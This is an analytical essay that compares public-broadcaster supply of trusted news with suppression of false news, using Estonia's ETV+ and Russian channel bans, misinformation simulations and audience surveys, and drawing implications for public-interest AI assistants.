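# Supplying trusted information or suppressing false information: the evidence from public broadcasting and what it means for public-interest AI

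## The two strategies and the terms needed to compare them

A society can protect what its citizens believe by supplying information they have reason to trust or by finding and removing false information. Estonia does both, often for the same people, so one of its cities makes a useful first case.

Narva is Estonia's third-largest city and stands on the river that separates the country from Russia. Some 97 per cent of its residents speak Russian and many have family on the other side, according to Chatham House's *Is Narva next in Putin's sights?* (2025). Some speak only Russian, as AFP's reporters noted in eNCA's *Next in Putin's sights?*. Suppose that one of these residents wants to know what the government in Tallinn has just decided about pensions. She can watch Moscow television, if she has a satellite dish or a good antenna. She can watch ETV+, the Russian-language channel of Estonia's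 public broadcaster. Or she can type her question in Russian into an AI assistant such as ChatGPT and read the reply. She belongs to a minority-language audience, meaning people who get their news mainly in a language other than the majority language of their country. (Russian speakers dominate Narva itself, but the definition goes by country.)

Estonia has used both strategies in television. In 2015 its public broadcaster launched the channel ETV+. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the communications regulator ordered telecommunications companies to stop carrying five Russian channels and one Belarusian channel (Huttunen, 2022, *Russian TV channels and products removed in Estonia*).

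ETV+ is an example of a supply strategy, which means producing trustworthy information, getting it to people and earning their trust in it. Each part can fail by itself. A broadcaster's accurate programmes may never reach the people who need them, or may reach them without convincing them. The 2022 order is an example of a suppression strategy, which means detecting false information or its sources, then labelling, demoting (showing to fewer people), blocking or removing them. The regulator acted against whole channels and did not rule on particular claims. Judging a source once takes much less work than judging each of its broadcasts, but blocking the source also removes any accurate reporting it carried.

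Both strategies serve what researchers call epistemic security: a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and act on them despite error, manipulation and overload. One published definition, in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, centres on averting threats to the processes that produce reliable information. A later one, in Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, refers to a society's "collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". Averting threats is too narrow a goal for comparing the two strategies, because a population that believed nothing would be safe from every falsehood but unable to respond to a pandemic.

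### Believing a falsehood

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive, though that intent is often hard to establish.

An episode from March 2026 illustrates the difficulty. A channel on the messaging service Telegram began promoting a "Narva People's Republic", a name that echoes the separatist entities in eastern Ukraine. *Estonian city faces Russian-language separatist campaign* (Rescheto and Kisinevskij, 2026) reports that Estonia's security services called it a cheap disinformation campaign aimed at the city's Russian speakers. BECID, a Baltic research and fact-checking centre, reached a similar view in *Narva "People's Republic"* (2026), concluding that the initiative had no real support in Narva and that radical Russian neo-Bolshevik activists were most likely behind it. LRT's *Thirty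 roubles and panic in Brussels* (2026) gives a different account, based on an investigation by the newspaper Narva Gazette, in which about twenty amateurs in several countries ran the channel to mock the authorities and paid a designer thirty roubles for a set of stickers. The campaign was disinformation if BECID is right, but closer to a provocation for its own sake if Narva Gazette is. Researchers can count the people who believed the story without settling this dispute, so misinformation is usually the more practical category for measurement.

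How many people did believe it? Susceptibility is how likely a person is to end up believing a falsehood. It is the product of two chances:

susceptibility = exposure × acceptance

Exposure is the chance of meeting a falsehood, and acceptance is the chance of believing it once one has met it. In the Narva episode, exposure rose sharply while acceptance in the city seems to have stayed near zero. The channel had a few dozen subscribers on 11 March, when Propastop, a blog run by volunteers from the Estonian Defence League, published a warning about it. The warning drew attention to the channel, which within days had 50,000 views a day. The city councillor Aleksei Yefimov said that nobody in Narva took the project seriously and that most people had learned of it from the media panic. This is one councillor's impression, but LRT also refers to local surveys with the same result. Meanwhile the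 German newspaper Bild and the broadcaster Belsat presented the channel as a threat to NATO. Their audiences had no neighbours in Narva to ask, and more of them probably came away believing that a separatist movement existed there.

Suppression works mainly by reducing exposure to false claims, for example by blocking the channel that broadcasts them. Labels are an exception, since the viewer still sees the item and the label is meant to make her doubt it. Supply works mainly by reducing acceptance of false claims. A viewer who has already learned from a source she trusts what the government decided about pensions has grounds to reject a false version. Supply can also reduce exposure somewhat, because people are not watching Moscow television while they watch ETV+.

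Suppose a person has a 40 per cent chance of meeting a falsehood and a 25 per cent chance of accepting it if she does. Her susceptibility is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10 per cent. Halving either exposure or acceptance reduces it to 5 per cent. Halving both reduces it to 2.5 per cent, so the second measure removes only 2.5 percentage points, where it would have removed 5 by itself. Judged by susceptibility alone, the strategies are interchangeable, and a government should pick whichever halving costs less.

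For a population, multiplying average exposure by average acceptance tends to underestimate average susceptibility, because the people who seek out a source tend to be the people who believe it. If half of an audience is committed to Moscow television, with 80 per cent exposure and 50 per cent acceptance, and the other half watches casually, with 10 per cent for each, average susceptibility is 20.5 per cent, the mean of 40 and 1. Multiplying the averages would give only 13.5 per cent. If a block then halves exposure among the casual viewers while the committed ones find another way to watch, average susceptibility falls only to 20.25 per cent, even though half of the audience now meets the falsehood half as often.

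Something like this happened after the 2022 order. People in Narva bought antennas to pick up Russian channels, and the more technically able set up VPNs, according to a report carried by the American station KVIA. This is called substitution, in which the audience or the producers of a removed source move to other sources of the same kind. The report also describes a father and son, Oleg and Ilya Federov, who keep one television on a Russian satellite dish and another on an antenna. The son said he could stand the Russian programmes for "15 seconds maximum". He has easy access to Moscow television at home but accepts almost none of what it broadcasts, while his father thought that most people in Narva believed what they heard on it.

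The Federovs also show why simply comparing audiences can mislead. If ETV+ viewers hold more accurate beliefs than viewers of Moscow television, the channel may have informed them, or people who already distrusted Moscow may have chosen ETV+. The second possibility is a selection effect, a difference between audiences that existed before people chose their news source. People also get information from sources other than television. In a survey described in ERR News' *News portals most important source of information for Estonians*, respondents of other nationalities named social media most often as a source (51 per cent), ahead of Estonian news portals (45 per cent) and Estonian television in Russian (32 per cent).

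Susceptibility covers only false news. This is a major limitation, because a warning about falsehoods may also lead people to doubt accurate reports, a side effect known as spillover. Researchers therefore also measure discernment, the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones, and use an information score that rises when people accept reliable news and falls when they accept false news.

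### Public service media and state media

Public service media, such as ETV+, are broadcasters and online outlets that receive public funds under a legal mandate and are meant to be editorially independent of government. State media, such as Moscow television, also receive public funds, but the government controls what they report. Media Manipulation Casebook's *State-controlled media* makes the same distinction and does not count the BBC as state-controlled, because the BBC takes public money but keeps its editorial freedom.

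The mandate is the set of duties that come with public funding. The *Estonian Public Broadcasting Act* (2007), published in the state gazette, Riigi Teataja, sets these duties for Estonian Public Broadcasting (ERR), the parent of ETV+. ERR must, within the limits of its possibilities, meet the information needs of all sections of the population, including minorities. It must verify news with reasonable diligence before transmission, keep fact apart from commentary, and provide adequate information when the population or the state faces a threat. It may not carry advertising, with exceptions tied to the broadcasting rights for certain major events. The Act also gives ERR the aims of supporting the Estonian language and the permanence of the Estonian state. A Russian speaker who feels unwelcome in Estonia may see those aims as a bias written into law, despite the Act's provisions on independence.

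State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix* offers a useful test of independence, classifying outlets by funding, governance and editorial control. An outlet counts as predominantly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least half of its annual budget. It fails on governance if the government owns most of it or appoints a majority of its board on political grounds. Editorial control is the hardest of the three to assess, because pressure on journalists is often indirect.

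The state budget provided €48.06 million of ERR's €58.83 million revenue in 2025, about 82 per cent, according to State Media Monitor's *Estonian Public Broadcasting (ERR)*. But its governing Council has seven experts, whom parliament appoints after a public competition, and one member from each of the six parliamentary factions. State Media Monitor found no systematic assessment showing sustained government direction of ERR's coverage, and it classes the broadcaster as "Independent State Funded".

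VGTRK, the Moscow group that runs Russia-1, Russia-24 and RTR-Planeta, is a contrasting case. State Media Monitor's *All-Russia State Television and Radio Broadcasting Company (VGTRK)* classes it as state-controlled on all three tests. The Russian government founded it, a ministry controls its financial planning, and the president appoints and dismisses its general director, a post Oleg Dobrodeev has held since 2000. Russian law also prohibits censorship, so one can learn little from a statutory guarantee without also knowing who hires and fires the management.

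Independence is a matter of degree, and ERR's is under some strain. In November 2025 the opposition party EKRE submitted a bill to dissolve the broadcaster and privatise its portals and channels. The European Commission has raised concerns about whether ERR's funding is predictable, adequate and free of political influence. When parliament changed the composition of the Council in June 2026, President Alar Karis signed the law but warned that it could harm press freedom. A supply strategy that relies on a public broadcaster has the same weaknesses.

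### How an AI assistant composes a news answer

An AI assistant is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions with a language model, often after searching the web. A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text, and it writes by repeating this calculation. Developers train it on very large collections of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Training also stores a great deal of information about the world in the parameters (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*). This information does not cover events after training, so it is of little use for current news.

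Web search fills the gap. When the resident of Narva asks in Russian about pensions, the assistant turns her question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the software copies passages from some of them into the model's input, alongside her question. The model then generates an answer from the combined text, usually with links. Details vary between products, but the answer can go wrong at any of these steps. The search may return poor pages, especially if few reliable outlets cover the subject in the language of the question. The model may misstate a good page, or use outdated information from its parameters where the pages are incomplete. A link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it.

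Supply and suppression can both operate inside this process. A company can exclude known propaganda sites from the search results. A public broadcaster can make its Russian-language reporting available to the assistant, so that it has trustworthy reporting to find.

### Why AI raises the question now

AI makes false content cheaper to produce. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports a warning from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute that people are using AI tools to spread disinformation after terror attacks and other crises. But false content also needs an audience, which the Narva channel lacked until the warning, although its stickers cost just thirty roubles. AI may also make detection cheaper, since a model can compare a claim with trusted reports in many languages. AI authorship is a poor sign of falsehood, as AI also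 writes news. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that it wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of US news articles.

The assistant is also a new intermediary between people and the news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, reports that about 10 per cent of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent call them their main source. Use is 17 per cent among the youngest respondents and 5 per cent among the oldest.

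Among people who use chatbots for news, 33 per cent use them to translate it into their preferred language, which a Russian speaker in Estonia might well want to do. The same share ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, so for them it already does some of a fact-checker's work. Across 27 markets, 9 per cent of all respondents use chatbots for news, and only 4 per cent said that they always or often click through to the original source. These are self-reports, so the true rate of clicking through could be lower.

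Some governments and researchers now propose public-interest AI, meaning AI models or assistants funded, run or governed for the public rather than for profit. This would extend the supply strategy to a new medium, and it would compete for money and skilled staff with efforts to detect and remove falsehoods. Choosing between them requires knowing which would leave people with more accurate beliefs. Evidence from broadcasters, channel bans and audits of assistants can help answer that question if it shows whether exposure or acceptance changed, by how much, and what the audience would otherwise have watched and believed. The answer for a national majority may not hold for someone who follows the news in Russian in Narva.

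## When small gains in trust outweigh ending belief in false news

The best strategy for giving people accurate beliefs depends largely on how much of their news is false. If falsehoods are rare, ending all belief in them changes little, and a slight rise in trust in everything else may do more good. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) tested this with a computer simulation in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* and concluded that societies should put more of any extra effort into raising acceptance of reliable news. They did not want to dismantle existing work against misinformation, which they credited with keeping it rare.

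### The simulation

The simulation has 1,000 agents representing news readers, and each may see a news item at each of 1,000 time steps. As with real readers, a few agents see many items and most see few. Each item has a 5 per cent chance of being false. On average, agents accept 60 per cent of the reliable items they see and 30 per cent of the false ones. The information score is the number of reliable items they accept minus the number of false items they accept, as a percentage of all the items they see.

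Acerbi and colleagues compared two hypothetical improvements. One cut acceptance of false news from 30 per cent to zero, and the other raised acceptance of reliable news by between one and ten percentage points. Raising acceptance of reliable news by one point, from 60 to 61 per cent, improved the score about as much as ending belief in false news.

The 5 per cent figure comes from studies of what people read and share online. Misinformation made up 0.7 to 6 per cent of online news consumption in American studies, 4 to 5 per cent in France, about 1 per cent in Germany and 0.1 per cent in the United Kingdom. It was 0.15 per cent of everything Americans read and watched. So 5 per cent is near the top of the range. But the studies cover rich countries and leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes.

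The acceptance rates are less certain. *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information* (2022), an appendix to the article by Acerbi and colleagues, lists the experiments behind them. In the most reliable estimate, which pooled 297 headlines, participants accepted 61 per cent of true headlines and 25 per cent of false ones. Experimenters had picked those headlines by hand, partly to avoid stories that everyone or no one would believe. Another team used an algorithm to choose popular stories from low-quality sources and asked people about them within 72 hours of publication. Participants accepted 57 per cent of the true news and 37 per cent of the false.

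### The arithmetic behind the result

A short formula gives nearly the same result. Let m be the false share of the news diet, r the acceptance of reliable items and f the acceptance of false ones. The information score, as a fraction, is then

S = (1 − m)r − mf

With the baseline values, S is 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.555, or 55.5 points. Ending all belief in false news sets f to zero and adds mf, which is 1.5 points. Raising the acceptance of reliable news by g adds (1 − m)g. The two improvements are equal when

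g = mf / (1 − m)

The break-even gain in trust is 1.6 percentage points at the baseline. It rises to 3.3 points if 10 per cent of news is false, and to 4.7 points if the false share stays at 5 per cent but people accept 90 per cent of false items.

Acerbi and colleagues report about 1, 3 and 4 points for these cases. The difference probably comes from how they assigned acceptance rates. They drew each agent's rate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. When the mean is set to zero, the cut-off removes the negative half of the distribution, and the rest averages about 0.08. Agents meant to reject all false news therefore still accept about 8 per cent of it. (The cut-off at 1 also lowers the 90 per cent rate to about 87.) Allowing for this gives 1.2, 2.5 and 4.2 points, which fit the published figures. The gap is small, but it affects the article's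 most quotable claim. If belief in false news really fell to zero, a one-point gain in trust would outweigh that only where less than about 3 per cent of news was false.

The same break-even figure applies to campaigns against false news that also make people doubt reliable news. At the baseline, a campaign that ended all belief in falsehoods would have no net benefit if it made people so wary that they accepted 1.6 points less of the reliable news. Acerbi and colleagues cite a digital literacy course that had a similar side effect. It raised acceptance of news from prominent mainstream outlets but lowered acceptance of news from less prominent ones.

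Suppression usually means removing false items, but the simulation only covers people ceasing to believe them. If people read reliable items in place of the removed ones, the score rises from 55.5 to 60. That is three times the gain from ending belief in false items, and acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 4.7 points to match it.

### If false news feeds on itself

Accepting a falsehood might also make a person less willing to believe reliable news. In *First extension of the model* (2022), each reliable item that agents accept lowers their acceptance of false news by one percentage point, and each false item they accept lowers their acceptance of reliable news by 1, 10 or 100 points. With the 100-point penalty, the score fell by about 20 points. Even then, a one-point rise in acceptance of reliable news raised the score more than ending acceptance of false news.

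In the harshest version of the simulation, accepting a single falsehood permanently ends an agent's trust in reliable news, because no rule lets trust recover. Accepting about thirty reliable items makes a typical agent immune to falsehoods. A rough calculation from these rules suggests a third of agents accept a falsehood before they become immune, which would explain most of the 20 points. Acerbi and colleagues compared the two improvements only after the simulation had settled, when most agents no longer believed any false news and the rest had already lost their trust. The same calculation suggests that ending belief in false news at the outset would have prevented nearly all of the damage.

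Accepting false news might also create more of it, for example if a platform recommends more of what people seem to believe. *Second extension of the model* (2022) covers this case. Each accepted reliable item lowers the false share of all news slightly, and each accepted false item raises it by 1, 10 or 100 times as much. False news took over in most runs only at 100 times, which Acerbi and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. But at the baseline, agents accept 57 reliable items for every 1.5 false ones, so false news tends to spread once an accepted false item has more than 38 times the effect of an accepted reliable one. For an audience that accepts 36 reliable items for every 20 false ones, the threshold is 1.8 times.

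### An audience that meets far more false news

Those last figures describe an invented audience whose news is 40 per cent propaganda. (The discussion of Estonia and Latvia covers the actual viewing habits of Russian speakers there.) The audience accepts half of the propaganda and 60 per cent of the reliable news, so its information score is 36 − 20, or 16 points. Ending belief in the propaganda would add 20 points. The break-even gain is therefore 0.20 / 0.60, or 33 percentage points, which means a broadcaster would have to raise acceptance of reliable news from 60 to 93 per cent to match it. Halving belief in the propaganda would improve the score as much as a 17-point rise in trust.

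The ranking of the strategies has therefore reversed under the same formula. The point at which it reverses depends on how much a programme can raise trust. If it can raise acceptance of reliable news by g, ending belief in false news does more once m, the share of news that is false, exceeds g / (f + g), where f is the share of false items people accept. For a gain of 5 percentage points, that threshold is about 14 per cent if people accept 30 per cent of false items, and about 9 per cent if they accept half.

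### Counting beliefs or taking shares

The information score is a share of all the items a person comes across, and a simple count of beliefs can rank the strategies differently. This table uses 100 items from the same invented audience, 60 reliable and 40 false, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Items met | Reliable accepted | False accepted | Net accepted | Net as share of items |
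|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 36 | 20 | 16 | 16% |
| Remove 20 false items | 80 | 36 | 10 | 26 | 33% |
| Add 20 reliable items, 60% accepted | 120 | 48 | 20 | 28 | 23% |
| Add 20 reliable items, 30% accepted | 120 | 42 | 20 | 22 | 18% |
| Replace 20 false items with reliable ones, 60% accepted | 100 | 48 | 10 | 38 | 38% |

Supply does better than suppression by count, 28 to 26, but worse by share, 23 per cent to 33. Its advantage by count holds only if people accept more than half of the added items, which a new channel with a sceptical audience may not achieve. Supply would still do worse by share here if people accepted every added item, because the net share would rise to only 30 per cent.

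The number of true beliefs is a suitable measure for someone who needs particular facts, such as a resident of Narva who wants to know about her pension, because falsehoods on other subjects do not make the correct answer less useful to her. The share of beliefs that are true is better for judging how far one can rely on a person's beliefs in general. Replacing false programmes with reliable ones in a viewer's evening is the best outcome on both measures, so the choice between them matters little in that case. It is therefore worth measuring whether people watch a new channel instead of Moscow television or in addition to it.

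### How much false news people meet

Two studies from 2026 estimated the share of false content in what people see on Facebook, one at 1.1 per cent and the other at 15 per cent. They covered different countries and years, and the researchers also counted different things.

The lower figure comes from *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), which used Meta's data on all active American adults. It measured the share of people's feeds that came from pages, groups, accounts and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation. The median was 1.1 per cent on Facebook and 0.1 per cent on Instagram, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). In that article Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation on platforms, points out that the study counted every source the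 fact-checkers had missed as trustworthy. He also cites an estimate that misleading posts about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers never flagged had 46 times the total impact of those they did flag.

The higher figure comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). Fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain judged posts from October 2025, 500 per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. The posts concerned five subjects prone to falsehood: health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. The table adds two columns calculated from Science Feedback's results. The break-even gain assumes that people accept 30 per cent of false posts.

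| Platform | False share of posts | AI-made share of false posts | Posts both false and AI-made | Break-even gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% | 10.0 |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% | 5.3 |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% | 4.2 |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3 |

These shares apply only to the five risky subjects, not to anyone's whole news diet. Half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation ("climate scam", for example), which probably pushes the estimates up. Using data from the project's first round, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* that the choice of keywords can add more uncertainty than the sampling of posts. The published margin for TikTok, 22.6 to 27.5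 per cent, does not include the uncertainty from keyword choice.

The table may understate the problem because Science Feedback's formula compares false posts with credible posts and opinions together. On TikTok, only about 24 per cent of posts were credible and informative, and roughly 19 per cent were false. Leaving opinions out raises m to about 44 per cent and the break-even gain to about 24 points, so a person on TikTok might see a mix not far from that of the invented audience above.

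What researchers count as misinformation can also affect the results within a single dataset. A table in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) includes a study of vaccine links that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged drew 0.3 per cent of the views, while links to unreliable sites drew 5.1 per cent. Jon Roozenbeek, a misinformation researcher at King's College London, says in a Pulitzer Center article that anyone who defines misinformation as fabricated news will not see much of it.

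AI-made falsehoods are already a noticeable part of misinformation on the video platforms. If they disappeared from TikTok and nothing replaced them, the share of misinformation there would drop from 25 to 20 per cent. The effect of AI may be larger than this, because the fact-checkers looked for AI only in images and video. TikTok's share of misinformation was about 20 per cent in the first round, in spring 2025, but the fact-checkers did not measure AI content then, so it is unknown how much of the increase is due to AI.

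On the open web, by contrast, the share of people who visited at least one untrustworthy site around a US presidential election fell from 44 per cent in 2016 to 26 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2024. These figures come from a talk by Ross Dahlke on American browsing records, which Bruns (2026) summarises in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* reports that AI-made sites reached more people than before but were still a small fraction of the total.

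AI could also raise m where good reporting is scarce. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) raises this concern about a referendum in Iceland, where trustworthy material in Icelandic was thin or absent on many of the questions voters might put to an AI assistant. If a search returns five false pages, they make up 5 per cent of 100 results but 25 per cent of 20. A minority-language audience can therefore have a high m even if no one has targeted it, and publishing more reliable pages would lower m directly.

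### A few people meet most of it

Averages hide large differences in people's exposure to false news. The simulation assumes that 5 per cent of everyone's news is false, however much they read. On Facebook in 2020, however, 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of all the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users, about 60 per cent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups came from such sources. If they accept 30 per cent of it, their acceptance of reliable news in that part of their feed would have to rise by 45 points to match the effect of ending belief in false news. Those who already accept 60 per cent of reliable news can gain at most 40 points, so no rise in trust would be enough.

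The best experiment available gives little support to the conclusion that seems to follow, that suppression should concentrate on heavy users. For three months around the 2020 election, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70 per cent, but belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, and trust in the media did not measurably change.

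The formula predicts something close to this for the typical user, since cutting m from 1.1 to 0.3 per cent adds only about 0.7 points to the score. It predicts a large gain for heavy users, but the researchers found none, although their estimates for this group were less precise. One explanation is that heavy users already held the beliefs or picked them up elsewhere. The score counts every accepted item as a new gain or loss, but a loyal follower of one page may see the same claim dozens of times.

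Rizoiu gives reasons to be cautious about the result. Meta was already running emergency measures against falsehoods for all users, and the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day and lasted just three months. Since then Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, and the researchers say exposure could increase considerably.

### Harm and cost

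The information score gives a false report about a film star the same weight as a false report about an election. If accepting a false item does w times as much harm as accepting a reliable item does good, the break-even gain becomes w × mf / (1 − m). At the baseline, a w of 10 raises it from 1.6 to 16 points. Acerbi and colleagues respond that every damaging falsehood has a reliable counterpart, and that believing the counterpart does as much good as believing the falsehood does harm. This holds only if the person who heard the falsehood also hears the correction and accepts it. Most reliable news does not correct a specific falsehood, so the danger of one falsehood does not make the average reliable item more valuable.

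They also cite evidence that most misinformation has minimal effects. But Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, found that Americans who had visited untrustworthy sites around the 2020 election were 17.3 per cent more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won. They used statistical methods meant to isolate the effect of the visits, but it is hard to rule out completely that people inclined to doubt the result sought out such sites.

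Published criticism of the simulation itself is hard to find. The public argument is about its premises, as when Mercier and the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden disagreed on Undark's 2024 podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* The premise that r and f stay constant when m changes deserves more scrutiny. According to *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people may readily believe what they read because they have adapted to environments where information is usually accurate. If so, removing falsehoods might make people more trusting of whatever remained, true or false.

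Acerbi and colleagues also leave out what each improvement would cost and whether anyone knows how to achieve it. A one-point rise in trust (r) is worth (1 − m)/m times as much as a one-point fall in belief in false news (f). At the baseline that ratio is 19, so raising trust could cost up to 19 times as much per point and still be better value. For the audience with 40 per cent propaganda the ratio is 1.5, so a modest difference in cost would decide which improvement is better value. The order to stop carrying six channels probably cost Estonia's regulator little, though some viewers bought antennas and kept watching. ERR needs tens of millions of euros a year, but most of its work is unrelated to Moscow television.

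## What people who use public broadcasters know and believe

Public broadcasters are the largest ongoing attempt to get people to accept reliable news. Researchers have compared their audiences with other people for more than two decades. In most rich democracies, those audiences know more about politics and hold fewer false beliefs, but it is much less certain that the broadcasters are the cause.

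### Eighteen countries in 2022

*News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison. The survey company Kantar Lightspeed questioned 26,000 people online in sixteen European countries, Israel and the United States in May and June 2022. The sample covered only the dominant language regions of Belgium (Flanders) and Switzerland (the German-speaking part) and did not include the Baltic states, so the results represent linguistic majorities better than minority-language audiences.

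Four questions tested political knowledge by asking respondents to identify their country's health minister, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, the head of the European Commission and a country outside NATO, each from four options. The share who answered correctly ranged from 35 to 61 per cent across the questions. Van Aelst and colleagues expected such questions to understate what people learn from the news, because people can know who leads the United Nations without having followed it recently.

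To measure misperceptions, the researchers asked people how sure they were that eight statements about COVID-19 and climate change were true or false. They used only four of the statements, dropping two because more than 80 per cent of people got them right, one because scientific assessments had changed, and one because the answers did not fit with the rest. The scale therefore covers falsehoods on which people disagree, on two subjects that divide left and right. It also places "don't know" halfway between being informed and being misinformed, so a viewer's score would improve if she merely became unsure about a falsehood she used to believe.

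Van Aelst and colleagues then estimated how each kind of news use relates to the two scores, holding constant age, gender, education, political interest, left-right position and the use of other media. The table compares the heaviest users of each source with people who never use it. The last two rows come from a version of the model that does not split television and newspapers into types.

| News source | Political knowledge | Misperceptions |
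|---|---|---|
| Public television news | +0.64 | −0.48 |
| Commercial television news | −0.39 | +0.28 |
| Upmarket newspapers | +0.44 | no clear link |
| Mass-market newspapers | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Social media | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| Messaging services such as WhatsApp | −0.66 | +0.86 |

The published text gives these figures as percentages, for example 64 per cent more knowledge. But read that way, Austrians who rely on commercial television would have 158 per cent less knowledge than non-viewers, which is impossible. The numbers make sense as model coefficients multiplied by 100, probably in log-odds, the usual unit for right-or-wrong answers. If so, a difference of 0.64 would raise an even chance of answering a question correctly to about 65 per cent, a substantial gain but much smaller than the published percentages suggest.

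Television news as a whole had almost no link with knowledge (+0.08), because the links for public and commercial channels ran in opposite directions. Any study that combines all television can therefore miss an effect of public channels.

Knowing more also does not always mean believing fewer falsehoods. Readers of upmarket newspapers knew more but were no less likely to hold false beliefs about vaccines or the climate. Readers of mass-market papers knew slightly more and believed slightly more falsehoods. Public television was the only source whose users did better on both measures. But political position mattered more for misperceptions, with a gap of 0.75 between the far right and the far left of the political scale.

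The link between public television and knowledge was stronger among people with less schooling, perhaps because graduates already knew the names. Upmarket newspapers showed the opposite pattern, so they tended to widen the knowledge gap. People who watched more public television held fewer misperceptions at every level of education, but this link was strongest among the most educated. Public broadcasters may therefore narrow the difference in knowledge between more and less educated people but widen the difference in misperceptions.

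### Where the pattern breaks

In thirteen of the eighteen countries, people who watched more public television news knew significantly more. The link was strongest in Sweden, Austria and Belgium. It was positive but not significant in Denmark and Greece, and negative but not significant in Poland, Romania and the United States.

Heavy users of public television held significantly fewer misperceptions in eleven countries, with the largest differences in Austria (−1.92) and the United Kingdom (−1.87). Poland was the clear exception, where the heaviest users of public television held more misperceptions than non-users (+0.69) and heavy users of commercial television held fewer (−0.30).

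Press freedom explains part of the variation. Van Aelst and colleagues used the 2022 Reporters Without Borders index, on which their countries ranged from 55.5 for Greece to 92.6 for Norway. The link between public television and knowledge was 0.27 where press freedom was one standard deviation below the sample average and 1.07 where it was one standard deviation above. The link with misperceptions changed much less, from −0.37 to −0.58. The researchers suggest that press restrictions directly damage the costly work of reporting, whereas anyone can produce a falsehood cheaply in any country.

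The links were also stronger in countries with higher average reading scores in the international PISA tests. But countries with more press freedom tend to have higher reading scores, and with only eighteen countries it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

### Did the broadcaster cause the difference?

A selection effect could produce results like these. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people distrust climate scientists and believe some falsehood about the climate. Public television keeps contradicting them, so 100 of them stop watching it. None of the other 800 people believe the falsehood, and 600 of them watch. Then 100 of the 700 viewers believe it, or 14 per cent, against 100 of the 300 non-viewers, or 33 per cent. Viewers are less than half as likely as non-viewers to believe the falsehood, even though the broadcaster has not changed anyone's mind.

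Controlling for people's politics would remove part of this gap, because doubts about climate science are more common on the right. It would not remove all of it, since people of the same age, schooling and politics can still differ in how much they trust scientists, and a model cannot adjust for a trait the survey did not measure.

Van Aelst and colleagues accept that a single survey cannot settle whether news makes people more knowledgeable or knowledgeable people choose to follow more news. They think the first effect is larger, citing experiments and panel studies (which question the same people repeatedly) in which people learned from the news. They also think the two effects reinforce each other, as informed people choose informative programmes and then learn more from them.

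However, the same table shows that heavy viewers of commercial television knew less than people who never watched it. Watching the news is unlikely to make people forget who the health minister is, but commercial television may crowd out better sources, or people who know little about politics may prefer commercial channels. If that preference explains much of the negative association, similar differences in who watches probably explain part of the positive association for public television.

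A survey of this kind is still useful because it shows who is well informed and how large the differences are. If it found that viewers of public television knew no more than other people, that would count against the idea that public television teaches them a great deal. But it cannot show how much a non-viewer's beliefs would change if she started watching, which is what a government needs to know. Randomised experiments come closer to measuring that.

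### Public money and independence

Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012), in *Auntie Knows Best?*, tried to reduce the selection problem by comparing similar people. They used online surveys from 2010 in Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The surveys had 10 to 16 questions about recent events in politics, foreign affairs, sport and celebrity news.

The researchers used propensity score matching. They first estimated how likely each person was to watch public television news at least five days a week, given their age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio. They then compared each regular viewer with people who were about equally likely to watch regularly but did not. The average difference in knowledge between the two groups is the estimated effect. They repeated the procedure for commercial television.

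The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.47 would move an average person ahead of about 68% of people in her country. An asterisk marks effects that differ clearly from zero.

| Country | Public television | Commercial television |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.47* | 0.12 |
| Japan | 0.46* | 0.24* |
| United Kingdom | 0.31* | −0.30* |
| Canada | 0.22* | 0.07 |
| South Korea | 0.02 | 0.06 |
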